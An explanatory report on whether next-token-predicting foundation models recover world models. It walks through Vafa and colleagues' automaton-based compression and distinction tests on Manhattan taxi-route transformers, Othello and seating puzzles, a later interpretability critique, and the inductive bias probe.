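# Foundation models and world models: does predicting outputs recover the state behind the data?

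## What is the difference between predicting outputs and describing state?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to new tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots, but there are others for video, proteins and chemistry. Most are trained to predict the rest of the data from a part of it. A world model describes the system that produced the data. It consists of the states the system can be in, a rule that matches each observation to a state and, in many versions, a rule for how one state turns into the next. AI researchers disagree about whether a model that learns to predict well also acquires a world model, partly because people use both terms loosely.

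The usual comparison is with the history of astronomy. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and his rules located the planets in the sky very accurately. They did not explain why orbits have that shape, and they applied to nothing except orbits. Later in the century Isaac Newton described the same motions through masses, positions, velocities and a force between bodies,

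$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton could derive Kepler's rules from this, and the same laws work far from the planets: MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) gives the flight of a cannonball, the tides and the launch of a satellite as examples.

A short calculation shows what the extra quantities buy. Take a planet of mass $m$ on a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a fixed Sun of mass $M$. Gravity supplies exactly the pull that keeps the planet on its circle, so $GMm/r^2 = mv^2/r$. The speed $v$ is the circumference divided by the period $T$, and substituting $2\pi r/T$ for $v$ gives

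$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3.$$

Kepler knew that $T^2$ is proportional to $r^3$. Newton's version also contains the Sun's mass, so an astronomer can use it to calculate how orbits would change if that mass were different. If the Sun were 5 percent heavier, a planet at the Earth's distance would go round it in about 356 days instead of 365. The planet's own mass $m$ cancels out of the equation, so an astronomer can't work it out from the orbit, even though the force on the planet depends on it.

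In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell uses the solar system to explain a scale proposed by the MIT professor Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions a person can answer with their help. The lowest is a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to a fixed list of questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where Mercury will be, but not how the planets would move if the Sun were heavier. That requires a simulator with the forces built in. Kepler's rules are roughly an orrery in mathematical form, while the simulator uses Newton's laws.

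### Two definitions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison into a test for neural networks. To define the test, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible outputs, and let a dataset $D$ be a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$.

They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset $D$ and returns a prediction function $\hat{m}_D : \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$. The algorithm might be a pretrained network plus a method for training it further on $D$, or a language model given the examples in $D$ in its prompt. The definition covers the whole procedure, and a different dataset will usually yield a different function.

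A world model is a set of states $\Phi$ and a map $\phi : \mathcal{X} \to \Phi$ that assigns a state to each input. A dataset $D$ is consistent with the world model if its outputs depend on the inputs only through the state, meaning that some function $g$ satisfies $y = g(\phi(x))$ for every pair $(x, y)$ in $D$. For orbits, $x$ is a record of where the bodies have been so far, and $\phi(x)$ gives their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The function $g$ could compute the force on a planet or the planet's next position.

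Under these definitions, the question "does this foundation model contain that world model?" is badly posed because the two objects can't be compared directly. A foundation model maps datasets to functions, while a world model maps inputs to states. The map $\phi$ makes no predictions without a function $g$ from states to outputs, and a prediction function doesn't specify which states it relies on.

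Foundation models and world models can both be related to functions from inputs to outputs. A world model allows only functions of the form $g(\phi(x))$. A foundation model produces a function each time it is given a dataset, so we can ask whether these functions tend to be ones that the world model allows. Vafa and colleagues considered two other approaches. Inspecting the network's weights is hard for large models and may not reveal how a model behaves on new data. Studying behavior on a single task doesn't capture how people use foundation models, which is as tools for new tasks.

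### An agent on a line

One of the systems that Vafa and colleagues studied is small enough to work through by hand. An agent stands on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5, and starts at position 1. At each step it stays put or moves one place left or right, and it reports which it did. It cannot go left from 1 or right from 5. A listener hears only the reports. MIT describes the agent as a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out each jump.

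Each report is a token, the unit from which a sequence is built. Here is one sequence of eight.

| Step | Token | Position afterwards | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 1 | stay, right |
| 1 | right | 2 | left, stay, right |
| 2 | right | 3 | left, stay, right |
| 3 | stay | 3 | left, stay, right |
| 4 | left | 2 | left, stay, right |
| 5 | right | 3 | left, stay, right |
| 6 | right | 4 | left, stay, right |
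| 7 | right | 5 | left, stay |
| 8 | left | 4 | left, stay, right |

A system's state is the set of facts that, together with any later actions, is enough to determine what can happen next. In this system, the state is the agent's position. The agent is at 3 after steps 2, 3 and 5, and the same futures are possible each time even though its history differs. The dynamics, or transition function, is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Here "right" adds one to the position, "left" subtracts one and "stay" leaves it unchanged.

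A system like this is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them as it reads symbols. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, an earlier paper by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, used finite automata to represent street navigation, game-playing, simple logical reasoning and chemistry. For the line, the map $\phi$ amounts to running the automaton from position 1 through all the tokens so far and noting where it stops. A listener can find the position by counting, because it is always one plus the number of "right"s minus the number of "left"s.

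Suppose each history is labeled 1 if the agent's position is odd and 0 if it is even. This dataset is consistent with the world model because the label depends only on position. If the label instead depends on whether the number of reports so far is odd, the dataset is inconsistent with the world model. "Right, right" and "right, right, stay" both end at position 3 but get different labels, so no function of position could have produced them.

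### Learning to predict the next report

Next-token prediction means training a model to predict the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. For the line, Vafa and colleagues generated sequences of 100 reports by choosing uniformly at random among the legal moves at each step. Because the next report is partly random, the best possible predictor gives each legal token the same probability, which is one half at either end of the line and one third everywhere else.

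These probabilities depend only on which tokens are legal, so we can sort the positions more coarsely by grouping states that allow the same set of next tokens. This grouping is called the next-token partition, and on this line its groups are {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. Positions 2 and 4 are interchangeable for predicting the next token, but they are different states because the agent can reach position 5 in one move from 4 and in three from 2. A predictor that has to be right at every step of a long sequence needs more information than the current group. If the agent is in {2, 3, 4} and moves right, it could still be in that group or it could have reached position 5.

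In this example, training pushes a model only weakly to keep track of position. In the long run the agent spends 4/13 of its time, about 31 percent, at the two ends. The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A predictor that ignored position and always gave each token a probability of one third would average a penalty of 1.099 per token, and a perfect predictor would average 0.974. Tracking position can therefore lower the average penalty by at most 0.125.

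Cruder scores can fail to show the gap at all. Vafa and colleagues checked whether the token each trained model ranked first was a legal move, and on the five-position line it was legal 100 percent of the time. But "stay" is legal everywhere, so a model that always ranked it first would get the same score without representing the agent's position.

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that predict each token from a window of earlier tokens, weighting the earlier ones by their relevance to the prediction. A transformer need not keep a running position between steps, since it can compute what it needs from the whole window each time. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a new task. On the line, for example, one could fine-tune the model on a few histories, each labeled 0 or 1, and have it predict the labels of others.

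That task shows how many labelings a world model rules out. There are 35 possible histories of four reports, so there are $2^{35}$, or about 34 billion, ways to label them all. Only $2^5 = 32$ of these labelings give the same label to all histories that end at the same position. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain five labeled histories, one ending at each position. More than a billion labelings fit these five examples, but only one of them gives the same label to all histories that end at the same position.

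The model's labeling depends on its inductive bias, the kind of function a learning procedure tends to choose when several fit the data. One model might extend the labels by position, another by the next-token partition or the last report. Some bias is unavoidable. Roughly, the no-free-lunch theorem (David Wolpert, 1996) states that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have generated the data, so an algorithm that does well on some problems does so by favoring certain functions. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe fine-tunes a model on many small datasets of this sort and checks whether its extrapolations follow a given state structure. A transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly did badly on this test.

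The wrong bias may do no visible harm while new inputs resemble the training data, but it matters when they are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike that data. Mitchell recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In its training data, lesions photographed with a ruler were more often malignant, and the network came to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. It could therefore mistake a harmless mole for cancer if there was a ruler in the photograph.

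### Other things that go by the name

The phrase "world model" is older than any of these networks and has picked up several meanings. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and use it to try out actions before taking them. Early AI programs had hand-built world models. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that the world is its own best model. The idea came back only with deep learning.

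In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error, a world model is mainly a transition function, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) puts this function at the core of the term. The agent can use the model to plan. For example, an agent at position 2 that wants to reach 5 can try out "right, right, right" in the model before it moves. According to *世界模型* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the first systematic deep-learning version in 2018. Their agent learned to drive in a racing game and could practice in a "dream", a virtual copy of the game that it had built.

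This sense is close to the definition with $\phi$, but the two are not always equivalent. If the inputs are complete histories, $\phi$ also fixes the dynamics, because we can find out what "right" does at position 3 by adding "right" to a history that ends there and seeing where $\phi$ puts it. If the inputs are snapshots, such as photographs of the frog, a map from photographs to positions does not determine what a jump does. An agent also cannot work out where it is from the dynamics alone. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore separates the state, which belongs to the environment, from the representation that a model builds from its observations. For example, a listener might tune in late, consider all five positions equally likely and then hear "left". The agent cannot have been at 1. It is now at 1, 2 or 3 with probability 2/9 each, or at 4 with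 probability 1/3. Position 4 is more likely because an agent at 5 has only two moves to choose from and so goes left more often. Such a distribution over states is called a belief state, and the listener cannot locate the agent more precisely until more reports come in.

People who study the insides of neural networks use "world model" in a different sense. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines it as a representation within the network from which a simple function can recover facts about the world. The paper's criteria cover the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work. Accurate predictions are not enough to meet this definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. Vafa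 and colleagues instead judge a model by how it extrapolates, regardless of whether or where the network represents the state, so a network could pass either test and fail the other.

Today the term "world model" is most visibly used for systems that generate video or 3D scenes. NVIDIA's definition includes video generation, as *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) notes, whereas other groups require the model to respond to actions. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, classifies systems by which part of a loop they output. In this loop, an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives observations that show part of that state. A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for people to view. A simulator outputs state, with geometry and physics that a person or a program can compute on. A planner outputs actions.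 For the frog, a renderer would draw the pond, a simulator would return the frog's position, and a planner would output "right".

World Labs classifies Genie 3, Google DeepMind's interactive video system, as a renderer. It acknowledges that the buildings in a renderer's drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the streets below. The boundaries between renderers and other models are shifting, though. In September, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model that works on text, images, video and 3D together, and DeepMind released Genie 4 on October 27, 2026.

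Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) objects that the taxonomy sorts systems by their outputs and leaves the internal model undefined. The same internal model could produce pixels, states or actions, depending on the request. World Labs would accept at least part of this, since it describes the three functions as projections of a single underlying understanding. The objection seems right about state. A system that outputs only pixels might accurately track every object in the scene or none of them, and the label "renderer" covers both cases. The paper adds that a model may infer a compact, useful state but render it badly, or produce very realistic video while losing track of what is hidden from view.

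This confusion causes practical problems. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that a video generator that scores well for realism may pass for a world model even though it cannot take actions into account, while a small model that plans well may seem too limited to count as one. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether an agent performs better with it. *Agentic World Modeling* warns that two reports of strong progress may therefore not be comparable at all.

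The rest of this report uses "world model" as Vafa and colleagues do: a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. Where researchers also model the dynamics, the term includes those too. Video generators, planners and language models may or may not have learned a world model, and their outputs on the task they were trained for are often not enough to show whether they have.

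## Does a model that gives good directions know the street map?

A transformer trained only on lists of turns can learn to direct a taxi across Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained several transformers this way and checked whether their directions matched the real street network. Counting legal turns was a poor check, so they designed a stricter one based on the theory of finite automata.

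### Exact and nearly exact prediction

The test applies to any system that a finite automaton describes completely, such as the agent on the line. A sequence of tokens is legal if the automaton can follow it without a forbidden move. A generative model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. It can generate a sequence if every token in it gets a positive probability. The model recovers the automaton if, after every legal sequence, it can generate all the legal continuations and no illegal ones.

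This is a condition on whole sequences, but Vafa and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a condition on single tokens. Write $m(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model gives to token $a$ after history $s$. The model recovers the automaton if and only if, for every legal history $s$ and every token $a$,

$$m(a \mid s) > 0 \iff a \text{ is legal after } s.$$

A model that gets all continuations right also gets single tokens right, because a single token is a continuation of length one. The converse also holds. A continuation is legal exactly when each of its tokens is legal after the ones before it, and the model can generate it exactly when each of those tokens has positive probability. So if the tokens with positive probability are exactly the legal ones at every step, the model can generate exactly the legal continuations.

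The proposition does not justify the usual test, which checks only whether a model's top-ranked token after each history is legal. The proposition requires the full set of legal tokens. Researchers also tend to treat a score of 99 percent as nearly a pass, but the proposition does not cover models that are nearly exact.

A simplified version of Connect-4 shows how badly "nearly" can go wrong. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for $n$ discs, and carry on until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is the number of discs in each column. Now take a model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If $n = 1000$, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes $1001^7$ states. In $1000^7$ of them no column is full, and

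$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

In more than 99 percent of states, every move the model could make is legal, even though the model treats all of the roughly $10^{21}$ states as the same.

### Telling two states apart

Two Connect-4 boards can differ by hundreds of discs and still allow the same next moves, so the difference shows only in longer continuations. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is legal after both or after neither. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s, states that a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class, so for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

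The next-token partition puts positions 2 and 3 on the line in the same group, and eight of the nine possible two-step continuations are legal from both. The ninth, "left, left", is legal only from 3, because an agent at 2 reaches the end of the line after the first step.

Vafa and colleagues call the set of sequences that are legal from both states the Myhill-Nerode interior of the pair. The boundary is the set of sequences that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at the last token. For positions 3 and 2, the boundary includes "left, left", "stay, left, left" and "left, stay, left". The order of the pair matters, so for 2 and 3 the boundary instead includes "right, right, right", which would take an agent at 3 off the right end.

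A model that confuses two states makes no visible mistake until a sequence reaches the boundary, where the states can be told apart. The interior, which contains the sequences that don't separate the states, can be enormous. For one pair of Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves, the shortest separating sequence has only four moves, but about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate the boards.

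The two metrics compare the true boundary with the one that the model's outputs imply. Take histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B$ be the true boundary of the two states, and let $\hat{B}$ be the model's boundary, defined in the same way but with "the model accepts it" in place of "it is legal". Write $L(q)$ for the sequences that are legal from $q$ and $L^m(s)$ for those that the model accepts after $s$. Then

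$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|\hat{B}|}.$$

Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state, such as "right, right" and "right, right, stay". A pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories, and 0 otherwise. The true boundary between the two histories is empty, so any difference the model makes between them is an error, and recall is undefined. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and reports both precision and recall.

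A model has to do well on both compression and distinction. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board would have a perfect compression score, since it accepts the same continuations after every history, but its distinction recall would be 0 for every pair of states.

Vafa and colleagues used two approximations to compute the metrics. Trained transformers give every token at least a tiny probability, so the researchers counted a token as accepted if its probability was above 1 percent. They also could not list every continuation, so to test compression they sampled 30 complete continuations after the first history in each pair and checked every token of each continuation after the second history. The pair failed if any token was below the threshold.

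### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues started with records of New York taxi rides in early 2014, which give the pickup and dropoff points but not the route. They matched the points to a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, each labeled with one of eight compass directions. They then generated routes in three ways. The first dataset has the shortest route for each ride. The second has "noisy" shortest routes, found after randomly lengthening the streets in 50 different ways to imitate traffic. The third doesn't use the taxi records and consists of random walks, which start at a random intersection and take a random legal turn at each step.

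Each training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the turns and an end marker. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states. Two transformers were trained on each dataset, one with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and the one that predicted held-out routes better was kept.

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
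|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top-ranked token legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

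All three models do very well on the older measures. Their top-ranked token was legal almost every time. Between 96 and 99 percent of their routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and the first model found the shortest route for 97 percent of the pairs. A linear probe, which is a linear predictor trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations, identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent on an untrained transformer.

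The two shortest-route models failed both of the new tests. The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly, but when two histories led to the same state, it accepted different continuations half the time. These errors appeared only in longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token, the random-walk model's compression score was 100 percent.

Low distinction recall is weaker evidence against the shortest-route models than it looks. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would reject many legal continuations and score badly even if it had the whole map. The test measures whether a model accepts every legal continuation, but these models trained on routes that include only a small fraction of them.

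Vafa and colleagues wrote an algorithm that draws the street map implied by the model's routes. It keeps the real intersections in place and follows each generated ride from its origin. As long as the turns exist on the real map, it adds the real streets. At a turn that doesn't exist, it adds a false street in that direction, choosing the endpoint that lets the ride continue longest. It allows only one street out of an intersection in each direction and limits how many streets can meet there and how long a false street can be.

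The researchers reconstructed street maps from 6,400 rides between randomly chosen intersections. The map from the random-walk model has streets labeled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the blocks in between. As a control, the researchers mislabeled one street in some correct rides, so that the share of faulty rides matched the transformer's. The map from these rides was much closer to the real map of Manhattan. They concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

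The control rules out the explanation that the model has the right map but makes scattered errors. In the corrupted rides, each error leaves the remaining turns correct. But a model with the right map could also lose track of where it is. It would then give several turns in a row that were correct for some other intersection. The algorithm would have to add nonexistent streets to account for them, so the drawn map would look just as strange.

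### Detours

A driver with a map can recover from a wrong turn. To test whether the models could too, Vafa and colleagues let each model choose a route turn by turn, but with a fixed probability they replaced its choice with a random legal turn. They made sure the taxi could still reach the destination within the length limit. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Probability of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
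|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The drop at a 1 percent detour rate is the most informative. Routes in the shortest-route data average about 38 turns, so roughly 32 percent of rides would include at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the route invalid. The objection about distinction recall doesn't apply to this test, because the model doesn't have to assign the detour a high probability, only continue from wherever it leaves the taxi.

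The random-walk model's performance hardly dropped until most of its turns were replaced. In a harsher version of the test, each replacement was the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The model still completed 93 percent of its routes when half the turns were replaced this way, and 51 percent when three quarters were.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety in the training data from the effects of data quantity and model size. Variety is the natural explanation for the difference, because random walks contain the loops, overshoots and wrong turns that shortest routes leave out. But the random-walk dataset was also 39 times the size of the shortest-route dataset, and the model trained on it had 17 times as many parameters.

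The noisy-route model is a fairer comparison because it had the same architecture as the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, put its training at about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its dataset, against 4.7 billion in one pass for the random-walk model. Yet it had the lowest compression score of the three models, and its performance collapsed after a few detours. The number of tokens processed therefore can't explain the gap. The number of different routes still might, because the random-walk dataset had about three times as many. Training a model on a random-walk dataset cut to the size of the noisy-route one would test this.

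Longer training made little difference in a later rerun. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size to the original for 30 passes over the shortest-route data. Compression precision was 0.11 and the share of valid routes with 1 percent detours was 0.69, nearly the same as the 2024 figures. The best of their new training objectives, which have the model predict several tokens ahead, raised these only to 0.14 and 0.73.

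Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that one pass through the random-walk data was not enough for performance to level off. They trained a narrower transformer for six passes with ordinary next-token prediction. With detours at three quarters of the turns, 85 percent of its routes were valid, compared with 74 percent for the 2024 model. They also reported a compression score of 0.65, but Beckmann and colleagues ran the original benchmark code on the released model and got 0.52, about the same as for the 2024 model. The longer training seems to have made the model better at handling detours without changing the compression score much.

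### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between kinds of data in Othello. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, so legality depends on the whole position. Vafa's team tested two transformers from a 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games made of random legal moves. The two models had scored about equally on the older tests.

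The synthetic-game model scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The championship model scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. With random detours at 10 percent of moves, the synthetic-game model still completed 97 percent of its games legally, compared with 5 percent for the championship model.

Part of that gap comes from the test. The compression metric used board positions from simulated random games, which look nothing like championship play, and a model trained on expert games can be expected to reject bad moves even when they are legal. As with the taxis, the synthetic dataset was also much larger. Still, the synthetic result shows that ordinary next-token prediction can produce a transformer that almost fully recovers an automaton, so the low scores in Manhattan do not reflect a fixed limit of the method.

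Later studies have also tested models on chess. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) used the automaton framing to evaluate models from their sequences, without access to their activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used an adversary that plays only legal moves and tries to steer a model into an illegal one. The adversary succeeded against every model in the study, though the training data and training recipe significantly affected how well the models resisted it.

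The last experiment in the 2024 paper tested language models that companies had already trained, using a seating puzzle. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. A new statement is legal if it fits at least one of those arrangements. If the statements are "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2", C must be in seat 3. "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3" lead to the same state, so the same further statements should be legal after either pair.

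Most of the models could solve a puzzle when the statements fixed the whole arrangement. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues gave a model two sets of statements that led to the same state, then asked it to judge up to five further statements after each set. The model failed if its verdict on any of these differed between the two sets.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
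|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle but passed only 21 percent of the compression tests. If its verdicts on the five statements in each test were independent, that pass rate would mean it contradicted itself on about 27 percent of the statements, so the failures aren't just an effect of asking five questions. In these models, solving a puzzle was evidently a different ability from keeping track of a partly solved one. All eight models date from 2023 and 2024, though, so their scores don't show how current models would do.

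### How much depends on the threshold

The compression test is very strict because all 1,500 tokens in the thirty 50-turn continuations have to pass. A model with an independent one-in-2,000 chance of falling below the threshold at each token would fail more than half of its pairs. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't show that the model generally treats the two histories differently, since rare failures at individual tokens could produce the same score.

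The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. If a legal turn has a probability of 1.2 percent after one history and 0.8 percent after the other, the model counts as accepting the turn once and rejecting it once, even though the difference is small and the turn is unlikely in both cases. Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold in a smaller set of trials and got these results for the random-walk model.

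| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They read these results as a trade-off. A low threshold accepts nearly everything, so histories match whether or not they should. They think every model is incoherent at any threshold. That is convincing for the two shortest-route models, which never reached 0.5 on either distinction measure. For the random-walk model it seems too harsh. At a threshold of 0.01 percent, its lowest score is 0.79. Another acceptance rule, which takes the most probable tokens until they add up to 99.9 percent, gives 0.73 for compression with perfect distinction. These scores fall short of full recovery, but the headline figure of 0.50 makes the model look worse than a slightly different test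 would.

### The right map and the wrong place

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues found a map inside the random-walk model. They averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection, which gave a direction in activation space for that intersection. On new rides, the direction nearest to the network's current activations identified the current intersection at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections. Linear probes also predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to, and they were correct for 89 percent of turns at intersections they had not seen in training.

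The model also used this information. In 200 trials, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection beside the destination. The model's next turn was correct for the new position in 93 percent of trials with the edit and in none without it.

They traced the bad routes to errors in how the model tracks the taxi's current intersection. The rides used to draw the maps had a median distance of 32 turns between origin and destination, compared with 9 in the training data. On long rides, the taxi can have made at least 60 turns and still have at least 20 to go, which almost never happens in training. Such positions made up only 5.4 percent of those in their version of the map test but accounted for 57 percent of the rides that left the street network. At these positions, the model's signal for the current intersection is weak. Because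 the model represents more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in its activations, noise can then make the signal for a wrong intersection the strongest. The model then outputs a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the real one.

Repeated detours push a taxi into the same condition, because the turn the model ranks lowest usually leads away from the destination. More surprisingly, the compression test also pushes a taxi into this condition. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, including the failures, the activations at the end of both histories pointed to the same, correct intersection, and the errors arose only later, during the long continuations.

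They confirmed this by keeping 60 pairs of 12-turn histories fixed and changing only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four turns away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 turns away, even though the activations still gave the correct intersection for both histories in almost every case. For this model, the score mostly measured how hard the rest of the ride was, although it was meant to detect whether a model recognizes that two histories lead to the same state.

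A high compression score can also mislead, because a model can produce consistent continuations that are mostly wrong. Early in training, a smaller model scored 0.40 when fewer than 2 percent of its rides stayed on the streets.

The explanation is incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every turn, the share of rides that stayed on the streets in the map test rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, but compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. Either the edit was too crude to keep the model's position accurate, or something else also goes wrong in the remaining pairs.

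The critique does not show that the other two models know the street map. The probes for where a turn leads were right for only 24 percent of turns in the shortest-route model and 12 percent in the noisy-route model. This agrees with the behavioral tests, which ranked the random-walk model far above both.

For the random-walk model, the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues were right that this model had not recovered the automaton, since it assigns histories to the wrong state on long, unusual rides. But they were wrong to infer that its map of Manhattan was incoherent, because outputs alone could not show whether the map was bad or the model had lost track of where it was. The difference affects how to fix the model. If its map were wrong, it would have to relearn the streets. Beckmann and colleagues instead suggest adding training rides that are already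 long and still far from their destination.

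## Does a model that predicts orbits extrapolate by Newton's laws?

The taxi tests examined trained models on the one task they had learned, whereas Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe measures how a model generalizes from a few examples of a new task. Their main test case was a transformer that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They fine-tuned it on small sets of labels computed from the bodies' masses, positions and velocities, but its extrapolations did not follow these quantities. When they trained it to predict gravitational force, its predictions fit no sensible law. The model failed partly because the orbits did not provide enough information to work out some of the answers.

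### How the probe works

The probe builds on the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a learning algorithm can do well only by favoring some functions over others. When a dataset is too small to determine the function, the one the algorithm learns reflects which functions it favors. Vafa and colleagues therefore give a model many small datasets and check whether it learns functions that the world model allows.

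For a system with finitely many states, such as the agent on the line, they proceed as follows.

1. Toss a fair coin for each state to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Draw 100 histories and give each one the label of the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on these 100 examples.
4. Use the fine-tuned copy to predict labels for a fixed set of other histories.
5. Repeat with fresh coin tosses until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

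They don't score the predictions for accuracy, because a small dataset can leave several extrapolations open that are all compatible with the world model. Instead they take pairs of held-out histories and count how often a copy gives both the same label. Write $\hat{m}_D(X)$ for the label that the copy trained on dataset $D$ predicts for history $X$. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{m}_D(X_i) = \hat{m}_D(X_j)\} \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big],$$

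$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{m}_D(X_i) = \hat{m}_D(X_j)\} \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over datasets and pairs of histories. R-IB measures the inductive bias toward respecting state, meaning that histories leading to the same state should get the same label. D-IB measures the bias toward distinguishing state, meaning that histories leading to different states should not always get the same label. These metrics play much the same roles as compression and distinction did for street maps.

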